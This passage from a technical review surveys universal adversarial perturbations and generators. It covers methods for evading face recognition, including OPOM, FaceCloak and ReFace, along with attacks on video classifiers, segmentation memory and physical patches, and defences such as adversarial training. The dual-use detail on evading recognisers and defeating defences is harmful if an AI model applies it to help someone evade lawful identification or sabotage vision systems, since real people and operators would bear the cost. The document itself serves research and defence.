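Clarifai, a commercial service, recognised 87.25% of the clean faces, 37% at β = 2 and less than 6% at β = 3, where the pattern is plainly visible but a person can still recognise the face. The test used more than 1,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, so the pattern worked on many people besides the ten in its training set. The service still found a face in 98% of pictures at β = 5.

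Rajabi and colleagues then found a simple way to undo the protection. A service that holds several photographs with the same pattern can take the median value at each pixel, which blurs the faces together and leaves a rough picture of the pattern. Blending the inverse of this picture into each photograph raised Clarifai's recognition rate to about 60% with five photographs and 70% with ten. They concluded that using one pattern for many photographs was a weakness, and preferred their second method, which blends each photograph with a different shuffled mixture of other images.

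A fainter pattern would be harder to estimate this way. If a pixel varies by about 50 levels from one photograph to the next, its average over ten photographs is still uncertain by about 16 levels, twice the 8-level limit used for later masks.

### One mask per person

*OPOM* ("one person one mask"; Zhong and Deng, 2022) creates one mask for each person, a compromise between one pattern for everybody and a new one for every photograph. A user supplies up to ten photographs, receives a mask and adds it to all later pictures.

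The simplest way to compute such a mask is to push each photograph's embedding away from its original position, but this may move it onto the embedding of another photograph of the same person. Suppose two photographs of the same person have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the mask moves the first to (0.8, 0.6). The embedding has moved a distance of 0.63, but a system that has the second photograph will still recognise the person.

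Zhong and Deng therefore measure the distance from a whole region that stands for the person, and maximise

Σᵢ D(F(xᵢ + δ), H), with no pixel of δ above the budget,

where the xᵢ are the user's photographs and D is the distance to the nearest point of the region H. They tried three versions of H. The class centre is the average of the embeddings, here (0.9, 0.3). The convex hull contains every weighted average of them, which for two photographs is the line segment between the two points. The affine hull also allows negative weights, so the segment becomes an endless line. In the example, the masked embedding is 0.32 from the class centre but zero from either hull, so only the hulls register that the mask has failed completely. The affine hull has the drawback of including points that may not correspond to any plausible picture of the person.

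Zhong and Deng tested masks with a budget of 8 on two sets of 500 people. In each test, they put one clean photograph of a person among more than 10,000 pictures of strangers, then searched for that person using a different photograph with the mask added. The protection rate is the share of searches in which the closest match was someone else. The table gives average rates across six unseen recognisers for masks computed on one surrogate trained with the ArcFace loss.

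| Mask | Ordinary people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody, from GAP's generator | 43.4% | 46.9% |
| One for everybody, optimised directly | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| One per person, away from each photograph's own embedding | 71.1% | 51.3% |
| One per person, away from the affine hull | 72.3% | 54.6% |
| One per person, away from the class centre | 75.7% | 58.1% |
| One per person, away from the convex hull | 76.5% | 59.2% |

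Fitting the mask to one person raised the share of photographs protected by 30 percentage points for ordinary people but only 9 for celebrities. On MobileNet, one of the six recognisers, a single mask for everybody protected slightly more celebrity photographs than the convex-hull masks. GD-UAP, which raises activations without targeting the embedding, protected fewer than 6% of photographs on average in either set.

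The convex hull was less than 1.1 points better than the class centre, which is much simpler to compute. Its advantage over the simplest objective also shrank when Zhong and Deng added momentum and random dropout in the surrogate, two standard techniques for improving transfer. For ordinary people, that gap fell from 5 points to about 1, and the convex-hull masks reached 83.5%. Improving transfer therefore mattered more than the exact shape of the region.

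The masks often failed when a new photograph differed clearly from the user's samples in pose or lighting, or when something covered part of the face. Masks computed separately for each image protected better but took 1.65 to 3.5 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor.

A more serious weakness is that protection drops when the gallery already contains masked photographs. The same mask tends to move two pictures of a person in a similar direction, so their embeddings end up close together, and the average protection rate for ordinary people fell from 76.5% to 17.5%. Giving each person five different masks raised the rate to 79.4% when the gallery photograph and the new one carried different masks, but lowered it to 65.2% against a gallery of clean photographs. A person who posts masked pictures for years would probably face both kinds of gallery.

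### A mask from one photograph

Ten photographs are a lot to hand over to a privacy service. In May 2026 Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, introduced FaceCloak, which needs only one. It works in three steps:

1. A face generator called Arc2Face takes the embedding of the user's photograph and produces eight synthetic pictures of the same person, with different expressions, poses and lighting.
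2. FaceCloak searches a gallery for two anchors, the face nearest to the user's embedding and the face farthest from it.
3. Ten rounds of signed-gradient steps adjust one mask so that it moves all eight synthetic faces towards the far anchor and away from the near one.

The far anchor gives all eight faces the same target, whereas only pushing them away from the user's own embedding would not specify a direction. As in OPOM, the user can add the finished mask to any photograph without further computation.

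The synthetic faces seem to be good substitutes for real ones. Eight real photographs gave slightly better protection than eight synthetic ones against the recogniser used for training, but they performed equally well against others. Average protection was 68.8% with two synthetic faces and 75.0% with eight, and using more than eight made little difference.

Yahn and colleagues report average protection rates of 85% to 88% for ordinary people and about 81% for celebrities, on six recognisers and with three surrogates. Their tables show large gains over OPOM, but the size of these gains is unreliable for several reasons.

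For ordinary people, Yahn and colleagues list figures for OPOM with an ArcFace surrogate that Zhong and Deng reported for a surrogate trained with another loss, Softmax. With the correct figures, OPOM's average rises from 74.2% to 76.5%, or to 83.5% with the two transfer techniques, compared with 85.4% for FaceCloak. For celebrities, Yahn and colleagues assembled their own set of people and photographs but copied the older methods' rates from earlier papers.

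The budgets also differ, as FaceCloak allows changes of up to 8 levels over most of the face but up to 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail. In a separate test of its components on ordinary people, the version without these additions had a protection rate of 76.6%, about the same as OPOM's convex hull. Adding the larger budget around the facial features raised the rate to 85.8%. FaceCloak's clearest advance is therefore achieving similar protection with one photograph instead of ten.

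Yahn and colleagues tested ten recognisers in total, but they used the other four only in an experiment that computed a new perturbation for every image, so it doesn't measure how well a fixed mask works.

### ReFace: one generator for any face

A person-specific mask has to be computed again for each new person. ReFace, by Hussain and colleagues, adapts the 2017 adversarial transformation network so that one trained generator can alter a photograph of anyone. It aims only at dodging. The generator's weights are chosen to maximise

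d(F(x′), F(x)) − λ · LPIPS(x′, x), with x′ = clip(x + ε · tanh(N(x))).

Here d is the cosine distance, N is the generator network and ε is the budget. As in NAG, the tanh keeps every pixel change within the budget. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two pictures by comparing how a separate, pre-trained network responds to them. The LPIPS term, weighted by λ, discourages visible changes within the budget.

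With an unlimited perturbation budget, the best attack would move every embedding to the opposite side of the sphere, which is why an attack can push the AUC close to zero.

Hussain and colleagues first used a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again, and passes detail directly from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging one. Its attacks were much weaker than those from 30 steps of PGD at the same budget, even on the photographs used to train it. The network was therefore underfitting, because a failure to generalise would weaken the attacks only on new photographs. Making the U-Net deeper or wider helped only a little.

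They suspected that the problem was how the U-Net uses its layers. Every layer changes the resolution, so adding layers mostly adds processing at very low resolution, where fine detail is gone. Their residual U-Net instead puts groups of residual blocks at each resolution. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The final version has 12 blocks on the side that lowers the resolution and five on the side that raises it. On the recogniser used for training, it performed nearly as well as PGD.

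### New people and new recognisers

Hussain and colleagues trained their recognisers on one part of VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. They divided another part into two halves with no person in common, trained the generator on one half and tested it on the other. Every success in the table below therefore comes from a person who was not in the generator's training data.

The table shows rank-1 accuracy in galleries of 100 people, where guessing would give 1%. SphereFace and DeepID are two training losses for recognisers.

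| Recogniser tested | No attack | Generator trained on one ResNet | Generator trained on six ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SphereFace | 84.4% | 0.0% (white-box) | 0.1% |
| ResNet, DeepID | 78.0% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| Inception, SphereFace | 78.5% | 43.5% | 5.3% |

The attack worked on people who were not in its training data. On the recogniser used for training, it reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 0.0%, well below random guessing, because it moves each embedding away from the right person.

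A generator trained on one surrogate transferred poorly to a different architecture, leaving the Inception network with more than half of its accuracy. Training on six surrogates removed most of this disadvantage, even though the six shared an architecture and loss and differed only in their initial random weights. Hussain and colleagues found the same effect when generators trained on Inception networks attacked a ResNet. A generator trained on one Inception network reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 30.3%, and one trained on four reduced it to 2.2%. Varying the starting weights seems to stop a generator from exploiting the peculiarities of a single network.

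All these recognisers learned from the same photographs, however, which may make transfer easier. For a more independent test, Hussain and colleagues used a publicly available FaceNet model with a different architecture, loss and training procedure, and did not tune the attack to it. This model was harder to fool than another ResNet, but the generator was still effective at a budget of 0.02, about 5 levels out of 255, and transferred much better than PGD computed on the same six surrogates. The PGD attack lacked the techniques that improve transfer in newer per-image attacks, so the generator's advantage over those might be smaller.

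The same experiments include an unusually fair comparison with a fixed pattern. Hussain and colleagues trained a universal perturbation by replacing the network's output N(x) with one grid of adjustable numbers and keeping the objective, the tanh bound, the training images and the procedure the same. On the recogniser used for training, the generator lowered the AUC further than the fixed pattern at the same perturbation level, so adapting the perturbation to each image helped. The comparison doesn't include masks fitted to one person, which were stronger than universal ones in Zhong and Deng's tests.

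The success rates for ReFace and OPOM can't be compared directly. After training on one surrogate, ReFace reduced the unseen Inception network's accuracy to 43.5%, so 56.5% of searches failed, but 21.5% had failed without any attack. OPOM selected photographs that recognisers nearly always identified correctly before masking, and its much larger galleries contained many more other people a masked face could be mistaken for.

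### Commercial services in 2022

Hussain and colleagues also tested two commercial services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Face. They had trained the generator using ten surrogate models, six ResNets and four Inception networks, without access to the services' own models. For verification, they sent each service 500 pairs of photographs of the same person and 500 pairs of different people. For identification, they searched a gallery of 500 people on Amazon's service.

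| Test | Clean photographs | Altered by ReFace |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, identification (rank-1 accuracy) | 82.0% | 16.4% |
| Amazon, verification accuracy | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| Amazon, same-person pairs accepted | 91.0% | 30.2% |
| Microsoft, verification accuracy | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| Microsoft, same-person pairs accepted | 83.0% | 2.1% |

Microsoft's accuracy of 50.1% on these balanced pairs is about what guessing would give, but it came from rejecting nearly every pair. The service accepted only 2.1% of the same-person pairs and, as the overall accuracy implies, correctly rejected about 98% of the different-person pairs. Such an attack could keep someone from being found or matched, but it wouldn't let an impostor pass as a chosen person. Amazon's identification accuracy of 16.4% is still far above the 0.2% expected from guessing among 500 people.

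In the same year, Zhong and Deng sent masked photographs of 50 people to Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. They report average similarity scores rather than the share of failed matches. Masks computed on surrogates trained on larger collections lowered the scores significantly, and did better than masks computed on a single surrogate trained on a modest public dataset. Both groups found that the choice of surrogates mattered a great deal.

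These figures describe the services as they were in 2022. The companies can replace their models at any time, so the rates may not hold in 2026. The FaceCloak experiments don't provide newer figures for these services, because Yahn and colleagues tested research models.

### How fast is fast?

The abstract of the ReFace paper gives a speedup of 10,000 times over PGD, but the timings in the paper support a smaller figure. The table converts the time per photograph into frames per second.

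| Process | Graphics processor | Frames per second | Ordinary processor | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed pattern | 0.19 ms | 5,300 | 5.4 ms | 186 |
| ReFace generator | 2.83 ms | 353 | 56.7 ms | 18 |
| One pass through a recogniser | 29.3 ms | 34 | 102 ms | 10 |
| PGD | 3.73 s | 0.27 | 365 s | 0.003 |

By these measurements, the generator was about 1,300 times faster than PGD on a GPU and 6,400 times faster on a CPU. Even the lower ratio may overstate the generator's advantage, because the table's 3.73 seconds for PGD is probably the time for attacking six surrogates at once, which Hussain and colleagues write took more than three seconds. Against a single surrogate, PGD might need about a sixth of that time, which would make the generator only about 220 times faster.

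The timings are also hard to reconcile with one another. Thirty steps of PGD on six recognisers require 180 forward passes, which at 29.3 milliseconds each would take 5.3 seconds, not counting backward passes. Some of the timings may therefore be averages over batches of photographs. If the generator's 2.83 milliseconds is such an average, a single frame could take longer.

For video, the time per frame matters more than the exact ratio. At 25 frames per second, each frame must be processed within 40 milliseconds. The generator easily met this limit on a graphics processor but missed it on an ordinary processor, while a fixed pattern met it on both. For someone with only a laptop processor, a precomputed mask could be the better choice even if it fools fewer recognisers.

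AdvFaces already took only 0.01 seconds per photograph in 2019, and Deb and colleagues had tested it on two commercial products. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless call ReFace, to the best of their knowledge, the first real-time attack on face recognition. ReFace's tests of transfer from several surrogates and its controlled comparison with a fixed pattern are more distinctive.

The timings exclude training. Training took 500,000 steps of 32 photographs each, so it needed gradients from each surrogate for 16 million images. Thirty-step PGD needs 30 such gradients per photograph. By this rough count, which ignores the generator's own computation, an attacker would have to alter about 530,000 photographs before the generator saved any computation. With fewer photographs, the generator still moves nearly all the waiting to before the attack.

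The timings also exclude the steps before and after the generator. Hussain and colleagues used dataset photographs already cropped to the face. With a live camera, software would have to find and crop the face in each frame, then run the generator and put the altered face back. On their graphics processor, about 37 milliseconds per frame would remain for these other steps.

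## Live video, physical objects and defences

A fast generator helps only an attacker who can change the image before the recogniser receives it. Someone who uploads a photograph can add a mask to the file first, but someone who walks past a security camera would need malware on the system, or access to the network between the camera and the recogniser, to alter the frames. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, used printed objects against a face detector because an attacker normally has no direct access to a camera's output.

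### Between the camera and the recogniser

Even an attacker with access to the frames has to expect other software to shrink, compress and crop them afterwards. Halving a picture's width and height typically replaces each block of four pixels with their average. A perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 like a checkerboard then averages to zero in every block and disappears, whereas one that adds 10 to all four pixels survives in full. JPEG compression also discards mostly fine detail, and universal perturbations may be effective largely because networks are sensitive to such detail.

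*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) cites earlier work in which JPEG compression sometimes restored the correct label but was too weak to be a defence on its own. In the paper's own experiments, a related form of compression lowered the fooling rates of universal perturbations. The difficulty was choosing how strongly to compress, because unnecessary correction often made the classifier worse on clean images.

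Cropping shifts the pattern relative to the recogniser's input. Universal perturbations withstood such shifts better than per-image ones in the ResNet-18 experiments described earlier. A universal attack on video from November 2026 also remained effective after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to one pixel. A blur that strong would almost erase a one-pixel checkerboard, so the pattern must also have had coarser structure.

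### Clips that can begin at any frame

A video classifier labels a short run of frames, called a clip. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li et al., 2018, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019) describes an attack on C3D, a network that classifies the action in 16 frames at a time. The attacker knows the network and can alter the stream before it reaches the classifier, but can't know what the camera will record. Li and colleagues therefore trained a noise-conditioned generator, modelled on NAG, to produce a universal perturbation 16 frames long, with a budget of 10. During the attack, the attacker only has to add these frames to the stream repeatedly.

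An ordinary universal perturbation would soon attract attention, because it changes the labels of all actions. Li and colleagues tested one on UCF-101, a set of videos of 101 human actions, with "applying lipstick" as the action to hide. Under this perturbation, the classifier labelled only 45.2% of the clips of other actions correctly. They then added a loss term that rewards correct labels for all other actions. With the new perturbation, the classifier mislabelled 84.5% of the lipstick clips but labelled 88.0% of the others correctly, compared with 91.8% without an attack.

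That result assumes the attacker knows where each clip begins. In practice, the classifier slides a window along the stream and may start at any frame. Suppose the perturbation has only four frames, p₁ to p₄, which the attacker repeats. A window that opens one frame late receives p₂, p₃, p₄, p₁, an order the generator was not trained on. Success on the lipstick clips dropped to 68.3% when averaged over all 16 offsets.

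Li and colleagues solved this by training the generator on every circular shift of its output, so that any 16 consecutive frames of the repeated perturbation would work. The table shows the share of target clips that C3D misclassified, averaged over all offsets. Jester is a dataset of hand-gesture videos.

| Action to hide | Trained for one offset | Trained for every offset |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.3% | 84.0% |
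| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.4% | 85.1% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 57.8% | 79.0% |

Adding the same still pattern to every frame worked about as well as the moving one on UCF-101, where a single frame often reveals the action. For the gesture "shaking hand", the attack's success rate fell to 70.9%, and C3D recognised only 54.8% of the other gestures.

An attacker could put a still pattern on transparent foil over the lens, which requires physical access to the camera but not access to the video stream. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) cites a demonstration in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera in effect added a universal perturbation to every picture. An image-conditioned generator can't work this way, because a sticker doesn't change with the scene.

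### Errors that stay in memory

C3D treats each clip separately, but models for video object segmentation carry information from earlier frames to later ones. A user marks an object in the first frame, and the model outlines it in all later frames by comparing each with features stored from earlier ones. This memory normally helps the model find the object again after a bad frame, but it can also preserve an error.

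Shen, Liu and Ding explained in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (November 2026) why earlier attacks often lost their effect. Those attacks tried to make the model output an empty outline. The outline is a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, but the model computes its memory from the graded scores behind those decisions. For example, if a pixel needs a score above 0.5 to count as part of the object, lowering the object's scores from 0.9 to 0.4 empties the outline. The object still stands out in memory against a background with scores near zero, so the model may recover it later.

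AUV optimises a single universal perturbation to damage the model's memory. In the first frame, it pushes the stored features towards those the model would store if the frame contained no object. In later frames, it evens out the features the model produces after consulting the memory, so that no region stands out. The table shows its effect on SAM3, a recent segmentation model, when the user marks the object with a full outline. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model's outlines match the true ones. All attacks used a budget of 10.

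| Video collection | No attack | Best earlier attack | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS17 | 92.2 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| YouTube-VOS 2019 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 14.0 |
| MOSEv1 | 78.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| MOSEv2 | 60.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

The best evidence for the role of memory is that the DAVIS17 score still fell to 23.3 when the pattern was added to the first frame alone. The attack also works when it begins after the model has stored a good view of the object. When it started at frame 20, the model's score dropped by at least half in 88.1% of the remaining frames that it had previously tracked successfully.

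Shen and colleagues tested some defences on a version of the older model SAM2. AUV reduced the model's DAVIS17 score from 89.0 to 12.1, and randomly discarding three quarters of the memory entries raised it only to 18.2. This defence always kept the entry for the first frame, which the attack had corrupted. Dropping video frames did not stop the attack either. However, the attacker needs the target model's gradients to compute the pattern, and the method may be less effective on models without a memory.

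### Patches and worn objects

A person cannot wear a full-image perturbation because it covers the background as well as the person and specifies a change of a few levels for each pixel. Lighting alters such small differences. For example, if skin has a pixel value of 120 and a printed dot has 130, halving the light reduces them to 60 and 65, assuming pixel values are proportional to light. The difference shrinks from 10 to 5, while the overall brightness changes far more. The dot also lands on different pixels whenever the wearer moves. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues note that small changes in the surroundings or lighting usually destroy an adversarial perturbation.

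The adversarial patch, introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2017, replaces a small area of the picture. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, the altered picture is x′ = (1 − m)x + mp, where p is the patch. The pixels inside can take any value, so the attack limits the area changed but not the size of the change. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, the patch is still a universal attack, because the same one works on many images, and it is targeted at a chosen class. When Brown and colleagues photographed printed patches in ordinary scenes, the classifier reported the chosen class instead of the other objects. The patches worked at different positions, sizes and angles, but anyone looking at the scene could see them.

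Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in 2016. In 2019 they trained a generator to produce frames that fooled a recogniser and also resembled ordinary glasses. The generator is useful for preparing the attack, because it can produce many inconspicuous designs to choose from. Its speed doesn't help during the attack, because the wearer can't change glasses for each frame of video.

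Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked MTCNN, a detector that finds faces before a recogniser compares them. They tested printed patches on a surgical mask and on bare cheeks, filming the wearer at close, medium and long range. On average over 1,000 frames, the detector missed the face much more often with the patches than without. But the attack required access to the network, and the patches did not work well on people whose pictures were not in the training set, so they were closer to person-specific than universal.

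### Training on universal perturbations

The simplest defence is to show the classifier perturbed images during training. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of them to each image with a probability of one half. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, which reduced overfitting.

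This lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2% and slightly raised the network's error rate on clean images. Repeating the procedure with ten more perturbations gave a fooling rate of 80.0%, so the second round gave no further protection. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that in such procedures the network overfits to a set of perturbations that stays fixed during training.

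Shafahi and colleagues keep the perturbation changing. Their universal adversarial training looks for network weights w that solve

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of the average of L(w, xᵢ + δ),

where L is the loss on image xᵢ. For each small batch, the method first updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It then takes one signed-gradient step that changes δ to raise the loss. The same δ carries over from batch to batch, so the method doesn't have to compute a universal perturbation from scratch each time. Training takes about twice as long as usual. A cheaper version updates both w and δ from a single backward pass, at almost no extra cost.

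The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The attacker computed a new universal perturbation for each finished network.

| Training | Clean images | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, with FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, with PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Per-image training with PGD also protects against universal perturbations, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points, while universal training lowers it by less than 2. The drop from universal training was larger on ImageNet. AlexNet's clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%, but its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. A version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. For ResNet-101, a deeper network, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%.

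This protection is much weaker against per-image attacks, however. Twenty steps of per-image PGD reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained against universal perturbations to 17.2%. When Shafahi and colleagues used Adam to update the perturbation during training, the network resisted universal perturbations about as well, but its accuracy under PGD was only 2.6%.

### Between one image and all images

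Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a single perturbation, updated a little at a time, could keep up with a network whose weights are changing. Their shared adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch, each shared by a group of images. A batch of 128 images with groups of 16, for example, needs eight perturbations. PGD adjusts each perturbation to raise the average loss on its group, with each image's loss capped much as Shafahi and colleagues cap it. The network then trains on the perturbed images. This takes about as much computation as computing 128 separate perturbations with PGD.

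As in the earlier ranking of attacks, a perturbation made for a single image can raise the loss at least as much as one shared by many images. A network that resists the best perturbations for groups of 16 images will therefore resist universal ones at least as well. Training against per-image perturbations gives a similar guarantee, but it prepares the network for much stronger attacks than universal perturbations and lowers clean accuracy more. Larger groups bring training closer to the threat that the defender faces.

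Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness by how large a perturbation must be to cause a given error rate. Their training method tripled robustness to universal perturbations on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and increased it fivefold on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 5%. The perturbations that still fooled the trained networks were clearly visible, and on street scenes they contained outlines of the scene the attacker wanted the network to report.

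### Removing the pattern before classification

Akhtar and colleagues protect a classifier without retraining it by placing a separate network in front of it. This perturbation rectifying network (PRN) learns to correct a perturbed picture so that the classifier gives it the label it had before the perturbation. A detector examines the difference between the PRN's input and output. If it finds signs of a perturbation, the classifier receives the corrected picture. Otherwise, the classifier receives the input picture unchanged.

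For each of three classifiers, they used the 2016 algorithm to compute 25 perturbations under each of two budgets. They trained on 20 of each 25, along with synthetic mixtures of them, and kept five for testing. On GoogLeNet, the detector correctly judged whether a picture was perturbed 98.5% of the time under the L-infinity budget and 94.6% under the L2 budget. It was meant to prevent unnecessary corrections to clean pictures, which sometimes reduced accuracy by 1% to 2%.

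The main measure, the defence rate, is the classifier's accuracy on a half-clean, half-perturbed set of pictures divided by its accuracy on clean pictures alone. With the defence, GoogLeNet scored 96.4% under the L-infinity budget. The clean half raises the score even without a defence, and other figures from Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the undefended score would be roughly 62%. The defence therefore recovered about nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

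The PRN was much weaker against perturbations from sources it had not been trained on. When trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations and tested on CaffeNet's, it scored 73.8% under the L-infinity budget. Mopuri and colleagues later tested the PRN on GoogLeNet with patterns from their own method, GD-UAP. It stopped patterns from the 2016 algorithm but did very poorly against GD-UAP patterns computed using real images. Several simple input transformations worked better than the PRN.

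Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the PRN secret. An attacker who has both the PRN and the classifier can pass gradients through the two together and optimise a perturbation against the whole system. They argue that their detector would catch the stronger perturbations this produces. Shafahi and colleagues are less optimistic, because attackers who knew about similar defences had easily defeated them with per-image perturbations.

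### Limiting a few dominant features

A more recent defence is based on the idea that a universal perturbation adds strong features that dominate those of the photograph. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly activity is spread within a layer. They converted the activations to shares pₖ that sum to 1 and computed the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Four equally active units give an entropy of 1.39. If one unit has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Universal perturbations made the entropy abnormally low in the deeper layers of the networks they studied.

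The defence uses gradient steps to change clean images so that they produce low entropy, then trains the network to give these images their correct labels. It needs at most 5% of the original training data and no universal perturbations. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. Repairing a network took 19 minutes on average.

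A targeted attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen label can still reduce accuracy. On VGG-19 after the repair, that label appeared on only 7.7% of perturbed images, but accuracy on those images was 43.1%, about 23 points below accuracy on clean ones. Across the seven networks, average accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% before the repair to 69.3% after it.

### Attackers who retrain

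A reused pattern is probably easier to stop than a new perturbation for every image. It leaves the same trace in many pictures, which allowed Rajabi and colleagues to recover a rough copy of their privacy pattern from a few photographs. Because it has to work on every picture it is applied to, its strength is also limited. Universal adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, which supports this argument. A defender who obtains a fixed generator can also produce as many training examples as needed.

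Attackers can respond by computing a new pattern or training a new generator. The 80.0% fooling rate after the second round of fine-tuning suggests that this works, as does Hayes and Danezis's 20-round contest, in which newly trained generators kept fooling newly trained classifiers. Defenders don't clearly have an advantage in computing time either. Shafahi and colleagues needed 8 to 16 minutes to compute a universal perturbation for an ImageNet network, about as long as Sun and colleagues needed to repair such a network, though on different hardware.

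But retraining an attack against the defended network doesn't always restore it. Shafahi and colleagues computed perturbations on their finished networks, and AlexNet still classified 42.0% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 49.5% of clean ones. Unlike in 2016, the network had trained against a perturbation that kept changing rather than a fixed pool of ten. The evidence therefore favours a defender who can retrain the whole classifier, at least when the attack uses a fixed pattern.

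An image-conditioned generator is harder to assess because it can do more than a fixed pattern but no more than the best per-image attack. The CIFAR-10 network trained on universal perturbations was 91.8% accurate under fixed patterns and 17.2% accurate under per-image attacks, so a generator trained against it could reduce accuracy to almost anywhere in between. The defence should stop a generator whose output hardly depends on the image, but it may offer little protection against one that makes good use of the image.

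*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (August 2025) tested patch defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how each defence works. These attacks substantially bypassed existing defences. They easily defeated SAC, which uses a trained network to find and remove patches, but PAD, which looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings, remained robust.

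Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, also worked relatively well. Zmask detects unusually strong activations inside the network, and Jedi detects areas of the picture with unusually high entropy, a measure of visual complexity. An attacker can design a patch that avoids both signs, but it will be less effective.
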